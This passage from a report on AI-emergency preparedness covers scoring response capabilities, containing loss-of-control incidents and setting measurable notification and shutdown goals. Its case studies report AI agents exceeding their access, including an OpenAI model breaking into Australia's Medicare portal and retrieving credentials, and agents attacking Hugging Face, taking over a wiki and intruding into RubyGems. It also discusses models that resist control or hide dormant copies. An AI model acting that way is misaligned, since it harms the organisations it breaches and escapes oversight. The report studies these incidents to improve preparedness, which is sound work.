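| Decisive-only | 0/4 | 2/4 |
| Insurance (severity 2 or 3) | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Insurance (severity 3 only) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A coalition using the no-regret rule would put the contact line first, and one using the decisive-only rule would put the shutdown power first. Neither would be wrong, because a contact line cannot stop a runaway model, and a shutdown power is little help if nobody tells the government it is needed. The last two rows differ because the researchers set the severity limit at 2 in their formula but at 3 in the chart of their results, where they call the rule "worst-case". Coalition members should agree on details like this limit before they see which projects benefit.

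"No-regret" is a slightly misleading name for this strategy, which the researchers describe as favouring capabilities that never backfire. The rule only excludes from a capability's score the scenarios in which it does severe harm, so a capability that helped in 27 scenarios and was disastrous in a 28th would still score 27. Planners should therefore check separately for any side-effect rating of 3.

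None of the rules accounts for whether governments could improvise a capability. A planner with a limited budget would want to consider this, because there is less reason to pay in advance for something officials could put together when needed. The ratings don't include prices either. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks capabilities but does not show how to divide a budget between them.

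### What the pilot found

Four of the five researchers built the set of scenarios and then rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with no capability rated more than twice. They call the results illustrative and the specific ranking tentative.

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries, led under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, containing deployment came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. If the set contained 28 scenarios, those figures correspond to nine scenarios and one. As in the invented example, the capabilities that help most often differ from those that end a crisis.

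Some loss-of-control scenarios required nearly all the capabilities at once. In the most demanding one, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, and the researchers infer that the whole response would fail if any one of them were missing. If so, even good preparation leaves a large risk. Twelve capabilities that each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, would all work only 28% of the time. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. One power-concentration scenario, about a race to build human-level AI, had none, perhaps because the list was missing something or because an emergency response could not solve the problem.

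The researchers also estimated how much of the need governments could not meet by improvising.

| Threat class | Share of needs that governments could not improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Power concentration | 57% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber | 36% |

Existing health agencies and computer emergency teams can probably handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, but no comparable body has practised containing an AI model that has escaped human control. This would be a reason to spend more on preparing for loss of control than its estimated likelihood alone would justify.

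But the paper does not make clear what total the percentages are based on. Suppose the capability was needed in 80 of 100 combinations of a capability and a scenario, and governments could improvise it in 30 of those 80. The gap would be 50% of all the combinations but 62.5% of those where the capability was needed. The choice of total could also change the order of the four classes, though the researchers found that the breadth of need was similar in all of them.

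Scenarios within a class differed from each other about as much as the classes did. A coalition could therefore learn more by varying the details of a cyberattack than by arguing over whether cyberattack or loss of control should come first. Davis drew much the same lesson from military planning.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the UK Government Office for Science. In their initial assessment, every scenario could occur in at least two of the five worlds. Most fit the "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn", so a member that expects slow progress could fairly object that the scenarios favour its opponents' view of the future.

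### How far to trust the results

Because the same people wrote the scenarios and rated the capabilities, any mistake in how they imagined a crisis could affect both. Few governments have had to contain an AI system, so many of the ratings are informed guesses. The team also tried having language models rate the written assessments. This might make the work cheaper, but the team says planners would first need to check such ratings against expert judgement.

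The finding that coordination is useful may partly result from the rating method. Coordination mostly supports other capabilities, which the raters assume are working, while containment relies on earlier steps such as detection, which they assume are missing. This gives coordination an advantage whatever the scenario. Planners could check for this by rating each capability twice, first assuming all the others are in place and then assuming they are all missing, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

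The researchers also note that most rules produced nearly the same ranking, and suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before deciding how much risk to accept. That would be very useful to a divided coalition. But some agreement was inevitable, because all five rules in their chart require a capability to help at least partly, and three also exclude severe side effects. The decisive-only rule, which sets a higher standard for effectiveness, changed the order. The researchers also applied all the rules to one team's ratings, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if coalition members rated the capabilities differently.

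Counting every scenario equally still favours the threats that appear most often. In the invented example, adding two more scenarios in which a model escapes onto a cloud company's machines would raise the shutdown's no-regret score from 2/4 to 4/6 without making the shutdown more useful. The choice of classes also favours some threats over others. Disinformation, which ranked third among experts' concerns in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, has no class of its own in the pilot.

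The paper is unclear about how many scenarios the pilot used. Eight in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another without explanation. Seven of the scenarios are existential. For at least one analysis, the researchers had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, so its comparison of global catastrophes with existential threats is incomplete for that class. These problems matter little in a demonstration, but in a real plan, members who disliked the result would use them to challenge it.

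Rating capabilities one at a time can also miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose a cloud company could stop a model either by cutting its network connection or by cutting its power. Neither is necessary, because the other would do, so a rule that counts only necessary capabilities would leave out both, even though the company needs one of them.

The raters imagine a government acting in good faith, but in some power concentration scenarios the government may be the one abusing its power. A power to compel shutdowns would then be dangerous, since officials could use it to shut down a rival's systems. For these scenarios, a coalition has to ask what courts, other governments and developers could do instead.

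### Studies that go deeper into fewer threats

A planner can fill out the entries in the table using other studies that examine one or a few threats in more detail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three dangers: loss of control over a rapidly improving model, theft of a powerful model, and use of a publicly released model to make biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues group this study with work on a single threat class, even though it covers three dangers. However, it uses only one hand-picked scenario for each danger.

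For each scenario, Wasil and colleagues describe the events, list ways to detect and respond to them, and then look for gaps. Working through the events shows the order in which actions have to happen. In the loss-of-control scenario, they want the government to halt development, secure the model and call a meeting of experts within 48 hours. In the theft scenario, they conclude that the government could do little once the thieves had the model, so nearly all the useful work comes beforehand. A table of response capabilities alone would show low scores for theft, but not that the work has to be done earlier.

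Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors inside AI companies, an expert hotline and emergency drills. Most would help with more than one of the dangers. The team started with a few detailed scenarios and also ended up recommending better communication, which gives the pilot's similar finding some support from a different method.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) divides the work of preparing for loss of control between companies and governments, which the pilot does not do. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model and practise raising the alarm. They recommend that governments protect whistleblowers, track computing power and consider making incident reports compulsory. They also warn that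 containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so money spent on containment may achieve little without better detection.

Two later works on loss of control suggest entries that a general list could miss. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on factors outside the model, including what people use it for and the environment they run it in. A coalition can change these factors even if nobody understands the model's inner workings.

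*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing a system from neutralising it. Containment stops the system from operating freely, while neutralisation prevents it from resuming when the restrictions end. For example, a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices, which could become active if responders reopened the network too early. A planner using the pilot's format could add "neutralise" as a separate function.

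Gruetzemacher also distinguishes incidents in which an AI system deliberately resists control from accidents in which automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, since the system may adapt to each one. The most extreme step is shutting down power supplies, which he acknowledges would do catastrophic damage. That step would fail the no-regret rule, but it could still qualify under the insurance rule, which does not limit side effects.

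Preparation can make even such drastic steps less harmful. Gruetzemacher proposes securing food, medicine and backup power so that a shutdown would hurt fewer people, and argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one. It is therefore better to rate a shutdown's side effects twice, with and without these arrangements, and treat the difference as their benefit.

Planners can also study one crisis closely by running an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a crisis called "Robot Insurgency". By repeating a scenario with different people, planners can see whether the same needs come up each time, which they cannot learn from one team of raters.

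### What a coalition has to add

The largest gap in the pilot is that all 65 capabilities belong to governments. In many incidents, the developer can act first and with the least disruption. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that developers be able to restrict access to a released model quickly, entirely or for some functions or users. In one illustrative case, a developer limits how many prompts users can send per hour. It removes the limit several months later, after identifying the people responsible and adding other safeguards.

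A coalition's list therefore needs a column showing who can do what. It might start like this:

| Capability | Who could provide it |
|---|---|
| Block the accounts involved in an attack | The developer |
| Switch off one function, such as running code, for all users | The developer |
| Preserve the records of what AI agents did | The developer |
| Disconnect rented machines | The cloud company |
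| Order a reluctant company to act | A government with the legal power |
| Find out whose agents are attacking | Every developer, each checking its own systems |

The coalition also has to plan around its actual members rather than the pilot's "generally competent government". Mengesha and colleagues describe what a response would require but leave auditing each country's capabilities to later work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes simple criteria that could start such an audit, covering whether a country has an emergency plan that includes AI, explicit arrangements for its agencies to work together, and a record of exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. Outsiders can often check these from public documents. A plan may still fail in practice, so members will also need measurable targets.

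Every member should supply raters. In the invented example, suppose a government gives the shutdown a 2 for side effects, but a developer gives it a 3 in both scenarios where it works, because customers in other countries would lose a service they depend on. By the developer's ratings, the shutdown's score falls from 2/4 to 0/4 under both the no-regret and the decisive-only rules, so a one-point difference removes it from the list. The planner should keep both ratings in the table. The members might then find that they were picturing different things and agree on a narrower power that covers only the attackers' accounts or the machines involved.

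To reduce such confusion, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that one person argue in words how a capability would perform and another convert all the arguments into scores, so that differences in the scores reflect what people believe rather than how generously they mark. Several raters should also score some of the same cases to show how far they agree.

Rating the full list of 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means rating 1,820 combinations, which would take one person about 300 hours at ten minutes each. A coalition that added 35 capabilities for developers and cloud companies would have 2,800 combinations to rate, and at least some of them would need several raters. It could save time by first rating a small sample from every class and dropping capabilities that nobody finds useful. It should keep those that help in only a few severe scenarios, since dropping them could remove containment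 from the list.

Scenarios should be easier to share than intelligence. Mengesha and colleagues drew theirs from published sources and point out that allies can exchange such descriptions without revealing secrets. Each member could nominate the scenario that worries it most, and the coordinator could then add combinations nobody had thought of. Where only one member can provide a capability, the raters should add a version of the scenario in which that member caused the incident or refuses to help, to see whether the coalition needs a second provider.

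## Setting preparedness goals that can be measured

A list of response capabilities shows what coalition members should be able to do, but not how well they must do it. "Disconnect rented machines" could mean one machine by next week or 10,000 machines within the hour. To turn an entry on the list into a preparedness goal, members must agree on a measure, a quantity, a time limit and a responsible party.

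For that capability, a goal might be that by June 2027, each cloud company can disconnect up to 10,000 machines running a named model within two hours of a verified request, at any time of day, in at least nine attempts out of ten. The measure is the time from the request to the last disconnection. The owner might be the company's head of security operations, who is responsible for the result and for fixing any failure. Without the words "at any time of day", a company could meet the goal even if it could respond that quickly only during working hours.

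Governments have years of practice setting measurable preparedness goals for disasters and terrorism. American and British officials use different methods, and a coalition can borrow from both.

### How American communities set targets

The Department of Homeland Security's summary of the *National Preparedness Goal* lists 32 core capabilities for dealing with "the threats and hazards that pose the greatest risk". The *Goal*'s first edition (2011) says that its core capabilities evolved from the older Target Capabilities List and apply to any threat or hazard.

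The definitions in *Core Capabilities*, a list from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, contain no numbers. Operational coordination, for example, means maintaining a "unified and coordinated operational structure and process". Without a quantity, nobody could show that a city had failed to do this.

States and cities supply the quantities through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA. City of Riviera Beach (2019), a review of one Florida city's emergency plan, sets out its three steps:

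1. Identify the threats and hazards that concern the community.
2. Put each one in context, including how vulnerable the community is and what the impacts would be.
3. Set a target for each core capability, meaning the level that the community plans to work towards.

In the third step, officials fill in the blanks in standard sentences. One sentence in the *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* concerns credentials, which show that outside workers are who they claim to be. The community commits to being ready, within a chosen time after an event, to accept credentials from a chosen number of partner organisations. A city might fill in 12 hours and 40 organisations, so that visiting nurses and electricians do not get stuck at roadblocks.

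Communities then use the same wording to measure what they already have, as FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2019) explains. If the city can handle only 25 organisations in 12 hours, it is 15 short. FEMA's guide to the process (2020) also provides standard wording for the impacts of each threat. But standard wording does not guarantee that communities will measure a capability. In 2019 the credentials target was optional, and communities did not have to estimate how much of that capability they had gained or lost.

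The system combines threat-based and capabilities-based planning. Planners start from named threats but develop general capabilities, and they set the target for each capability by the threat that would strain it most. Suppose a flood would leave 2,000 people in a city without shelter and an earthquake would leave 15,000. The city would plan to shelter 15,000 people, but the flood might still determine how many boats it needs.

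This partly suits a divided coalition, because members only have to agree on which threats to include, not on which is most likely. But including a threat can be expensive, since a single demanding one raises the level of preparedness that everyone has to fund. A member that finds the earthquake far-fetched still has to help pay for 13,000 extra beds.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to review preparedness policy and recommend how to move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. The order started reviews but did not itself replace the Goal or the THIRA. A note in FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal* lists only "minor administrative updates" that month to comply with executive orders it does not name. A risk-informed approach need not differ much from the existing one, since the Goal already singled out the greatest risks and communities already started from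 their own threats. Dropping capabilities that serve only low-ranked risks would be a larger change, but an AI coalition could not do the same because its members do not agree on a ranking.

### How British officials plan for shared consequences

A storm, a cyberattack or sabotage can cut off a city's electricity, and hospitals need generators in each case. British planners therefore identify consequences that many risks share and ask whether the country could cope with them. They also look at how one failure causes others. The UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* describes how the Cabinet Office mapped existing plans and capabilities against these cascading impacts to find gaps.

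In the National Capabilities Assessment, UK officials judge how ready the government is for the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its National Resilience Planning Assumptions. A reasonable worst case is the worst version of a risk that experts consider plausible. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the findings, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A coalition needs a similar team because members who assess themselves have a reason to overrate their own readiness.

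The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see what level each capability reached. An AI coalition might also keep its scores private, because a list of its weakest points would help an attacker, but it can still publish its goals. For example, Britain's critical minerals strategy aims to meet 10% of demand from domestic production and 20% from recycling, with no more than 60% of any mineral coming from a single country. The 60% limit protects manufacturers whether a war, an export ban or a flooded mine interrupts supplies, so ministers could set it without deciding which was most likely.

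The British system still depends on named risks, because each reasonable worst case describes one. Officials have since broadened the influenza-based pandemic scenario to include all five routes of transmission. The Cabinet Office reports that officials are reviewing the method so that it considers several scenarios for a risk, with changes to follow from 2027. Separate assessments of local responders cover capabilities that suit many emergencies, such as evacuation and shelter, as well as capabilities for one kind of emergency, such as animal disease.

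An AI coalition could write its own list of common consequences. For example, an organisation might find unknown AI agents in its systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Criminals, a foreign state or a runaway test could all cause this, and the coalition could set one goal for all three cases, such as having every developer check its own systems and reply within four hours.

### Ten practices without numbers

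The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are a useful starting point. The three US agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Members can adopt them without agreeing on which threat is most likely, because a developer needs to monitor its agents and be able to shut them down no matter what they do wrong. The practices don't cover deliberate misuse, which would need further goals.

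National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten, and none has a number or deadline of its own.

| Stage | Practices | What members would have to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | How fast staff can stop an agent; how often they hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | What share of forbidden actions the monitors catch, and how soon |
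| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | How long to keep records; how many agents to stop, and how fast |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Which tests the controls must pass |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | How soon, and in what share of cases |

Some of the advice is still easy to check. For example, a developer can replay the incident before restarting its agents to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Other advice uses words such as "rapidly" instead of setting a time limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to share details with the public "as early as feasible", which one company could interpret as two days and another as two months.

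The agencies had reason to avoid fixed numbers, since they expect new technical solutions to change how developers carry out the practices. But NIST has let organisations set their own numbers before. One of its older security controls, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires staff to report suspected incidents within an "organization-defined time period". Each organisation fills in the blank, as with FEMA's sentences. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guidance and examine how organisations share information. The update could include similar blanks for AI incidents.

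### A shutdown goal and a notification goal

The sixth practice includes automatically shutting down the agents involved in an incident and pausing similar ones. A preparedness goal might require the developer to stop the agents involved within ten minutes of an alert and to pause every other copy of the model in the same kind of test, up to 50,000 agents, within one hour. The developer would have to meet both deadlines in at least 19 of 20 unannounced trials. The number of agents matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July experiments, and a shutdown tool that had worked on 100 might not work on that many.

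The alert that led OpenAI staff to the agents came on 19 July, a week after activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. OpenAI could have met this goal by pausing every agent within an hour of the alert and still prevented almost none of the harm to Hugging Face. The coalition therefore also needs to limit the time between the first forbidden action and the alert. Investigators can work out that time from the logs after an incident.

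Under the eighth practice, developers should notify the organisations whose systems their agents compromised. A first draft of the goal might be to notify affected parties within 72 hours in 95% of cases. Members can test this wording on a real incident before adopting it.

### What happened after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gained access to non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

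The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of earlier test and training runs. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

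The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. That early report dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) place it in June.

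Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

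In this case, waiting did not produce an accurate notice. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Waiting does have some merit, since a hasty notice can be wrong and frequent false alarms would teach recipients to ignore them. But an early notice with a promise of corrections would have given the agency time to change its passwords.

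The government was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

Under the draft goal, OpenAI's notice would correctly have counted as late. But if OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 13 August, it would have met the goal, even if the national cyber officials had again heard nothing for nine days. The goal also gives a developer no reason to look for incidents, because the time limit starts only when the developer finds one. A better version assigns separate parts to different owners.

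| What members measure | Owner | Time limit | Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the developer's discovery of it | Developer | 7 days | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to acknowledgement by a responsible official at the affected organisation | Developer | 24 hours | About 30 days |
| From the first notice to national cyber officials learning of it | Affected agency | 24 hours | 9 days |
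| From the first notice to a technical briefing | Developer | 72 hours | 12 days |

The coalition could require members to meet each limit in 95% of cases and explain every miss. These limits are illustrative, but OpenAI's own conduct gives some support for the 24-hour one. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and described the incident publicly the next day, which suggests it can move quickly when it treats an event as a security incident.

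### Delays at other companies

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compares OpenAI's 84-day delay in notifying Australia of the breach with two other delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

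Each of these figures covers a different interval, so they do not show which company was quickest. The first interval ended when the developer notified the victim, the second when someone detected the incident, and the third when the developer confirmed it. Members can compare their performance only if they all start and stop timing at the same points.

Under a framework from September 2026, OpenAI aims to publicly disclose straightforward cases of misbehaviour by its models within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable, even though outsiders have most at stake in them. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times'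 *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). To make that commitment measurable, "immediately" should be replaced with a specific deadline. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm, but those reports go to the authorities rather than to affected parties, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains.

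### Three ways to choose the level

Members can set a goal to handle the worst scenario, to cover most scenarios, or to reach the best level they can afford. In ten invented scenarios, a dangerous model is running on rented machines. Depending on the scenario, responders have 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18, 24, 36 or 72 hours after the first alert before the model spreads beyond their reach. The costs below are also invented, and the coalition has $5 million a year to spend.

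| How members choose the level | Time limit for shutdown | Scenarios covered | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scenario | 1 hour | 10 of 10 | $40 million |
| At least 80% of scenarios | 4 hours | 8 of 10 | $12 million |
| Best affordable level | 12 hours | 5 of 10 | $4 million |

Planning for the worst scenario resembles the American rule and covers every scenario on the list. But it also lets any member raise everyone's costs by proposing a more extreme scenario, such as one in which responders have only 20 minutes. British planners limit this by considering only plausible worst cases, though coalition members often disagree about what is plausible.

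A level that covers most scenarios costs much less and does not depend on one extreme case. But as with the pilot's scores, the result depends on which scenarios members include. If they added five slow ones, a six-hour limit would cover 12 of 15, which is also 80%. Members also need to look at which scenarios the level does not cover. If the two fastest scenarios are the ones that could kill millions of people, covering the other eight is not enough, and the coalition should look for another way to deal with those two, such as preventing the model from reaching rented machines at all.

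Members can deliver a goal set at the affordable level. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age. Small developers could not match that, so a discovery goal based on OpenAI's budget would exclude them. But if members look only at the budget, they may never learn that their 12-hour limit fails in half the scenarios.

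The coalition can combine the last two methods. It could commit to 12 hours by mid-2027, which it can afford, and state that it needs four hours to cover most scenarios. Members can then point to the specific gap when they ask for more money, and nobody can mistake the 12-hour goal for adequate preparation.

### How goals go wrong

Counting documents is easier than measuring performance. One of the American targets covers how often the authorities review and update their cyber incident plans, but a city could update its plan every six months and still be unable to follow it. Services Australia had an address for security reports, and staff checked it every day, so it would have passed an audit that looked only for a reporting channel. A test message sent at 2.42 a.m., when OpenAI's email arrived, would have revealed the delay.

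Members may also set goals they already meet. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If the coalition had based a 90-day limit on such delays, OpenAI's notice to Australia would have met it. Maintaining good performance can be a sensible goal, as long as members work out what an incident requires before they look at their current practice. They should also record their current performance next to each goal, so that outsiders can see whether meeting it would require any improvement.

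The share of cases in which a developer meets a goal depends on which cases it counts. According to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw it as another instance of behaviour it had already documented. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders reported them publicly.

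The coalition has to define in advance which events count, and to include those that outsiders find. Suppose a developer notifies the victims on time in all 15 cases it has recorded, and outsiders then discover 25 more that it never reported. Its success rate falls from 100% to 37.5%. The definition should probably also cover near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to get past another organisation's access controls. The US agencies have left a common scale for incident severity to future work, so members would have to agree on one themselves.

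An average response time can hide one slow company. If four cloud companies can each disconnect a model in two hours and a fifth needs 42 hours, the average is ten hours, which meets a 12-hour goal. But disconnecting a model on the fifth company's machines would still take 42 hours, and a model that can move between companies may end up there. Every company has to meet the limit separately, and the coalition should report the slowest time alongside the average.

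The same thing can happen within a single response. A developer might discover an incident in an hour and a cloud company might need only ten minutes to act, but neither helps if the developer's request sits unread all weekend. Members should therefore time the whole sequence, from the first alert to the final disconnection, as well as each part.

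## Choosing a common package when members weigh threats differently

A coalition will usually set more preparedness goals than it can afford to meet, so its members have to choose a package of measures that fits the budget. Members who fear different threats may still choose the same package for different reasons. If they don't, they need a way to decide which package to adopt.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

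In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges with opposed philosophies decide cases together. They agree on the result, and perhaps on a modest principle that supports it, without having to agree on the deeper theory. Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. People can back the same law because they think humans have duties to nature, because losing a species could upset an ecosystem, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

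In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where some researchers are concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and others with the dangers of much more advanced AI. Both groups could support more caution in publishing research that others might misuse, some because they worry about fraud and misinformation, and others because they worry about the eventual open release of far more capable systems.

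Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. A divided coalition's dispute will probably last. Weeks of structured debate barely moved the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Members may disagree about the urgency, because those who expect slow progress in AI will see less need to hurry.

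Some historical evidence suggests that presenting a united front helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have missed a similar chance. But a few cases cannot establish that unity caused the outcome, and these scientists were advising governments, whereas coalition members also have to split the cost of their measures.

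Members need to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas warn that a sloppy agreement may rest on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the remaining dispute.

### When a hard case exposes the difference

Members who have never discussed their reasons for a measure do not know which cases they agree on. Suppose a government and a developer agree that cloud companies should disconnect any machine running a dangerous model. The government is thinking of hackers, and the developer of models that escape control. Then a customer's AI agent starts copying itself onto extra rented machines, though it has not yet harmed anyone. The developer wants the machines disconnected within the hour, while the government sees a paying customer with a software fault. Both believe they are applying the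 agreement, and they discover during an incident that they interpret it differently.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle in this way. Members may never settle the underlying theory, but they can test the wording on awkward cases before they sign. In this example, they could replace "dangerous" with something observable, such as a model copying itself onto machines that its operator has not authorised. If they cannot agree on a case, they can list it as not covered so that no member relies on getting help with it.

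Members may also settle on a package too early. Stix and Maas regard these agreements as stopgaps and point out that quickly adopting one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led everyone involved to prefer another. Setting a fixed date to reopen the agreement limits this risk.

### Robust Decision Making

Planners can search systematically for measures that members with different views will support. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and other researchers at RAND developed a method for this, called Robust Decision Making. In ordinary risk analysis, planners start from an agreed forecast and look for the plan that suits it best. In Robust Decision Making they start from several candidate plans and work in four steps:

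1. They run each plan through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
2. They look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
3. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, or add a fallback, and test it again.
4. They show decision-makers which conditions would still defeat each plan, so that the argument is about whether those conditions are plausible enough to matter.

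In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River published a study that used this method. Nobody knew how much water the river would carry in later decades. The planners compared packages of measures that reflected different preferences. One favoured dependable technology, and another favoured low energy use and healthier streams. A third contained only the measures in both, so people with either preference could support it.

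The Colorado planners had long records of the river's flow and a well-established model of its reservoirs. An AI coalition has no comparable records or model, so it would base its possible futures on judgements like the ratings in the 2026 pilot. Members can still use the method to see which of their disagreements affect the choice.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a coalition can afford one of four packages. Three each target one threat class, and the fourth, the general package, consists of measures such as contact lines and joint drills. The table gives each package's benefit, in points, in three kinds of incident.

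| Package | Cyber incident | Biological incident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| Biological | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| Containment | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| General | 55 | 50 | 55 |

Each member assigns a weight to each of the three kinds of incident, and its weights add up to 1. A weight combines how likely the member thinks that kind of incident is with how much the member cares about the harm. To score a package, a member multiplies each benefit by the matching weight and adds the results. Government C's score for the cyber package is 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 59.

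| Member | Weights (cyber, biological, loss of control) | Cyber package | Biological package | Containment package | General package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 29 | 20 | 52 | 54 |
| Developer B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 44 | 35 | 17.5 | 53 |
| Government C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 59 | 20 | 19.5 | 54 |
| Government D | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 29 | 50 | 15.5 | 52 |

The general package scores highest for every member except Government C, for which it scores 54 points and the cyber package scores 59. Developer A and Government D prefer the general package to the one aimed at the threat each fears most, but by only two points.

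An analyst using Robust Decision Making would ask how far the weights could move before the choice changed. With these benefits, the general package is best for any member that puts no more than 58% of its weight on a single threat class, and for some that put slightly more. Government C puts 70% on cyber incidents, but it would also choose the general package if it lowered that to 62% and kept the other two weights in proportion. As in the earlier break-even example, the members only have to settle the disagreement that affects the choice: whether Government C has good reason to put so much weight on cyber incidents.

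Planners can also compare the packages by regret, which doesn't require weights. If a biological incident occurs, the best package is worth 80 points and the general one 50, so choosing the general one has a regret of 30 points.

| Package | Regret in a cyber incident | Regret in a biological incident | Regret in a loss of control | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
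| Biological | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Containment | 65 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| General | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

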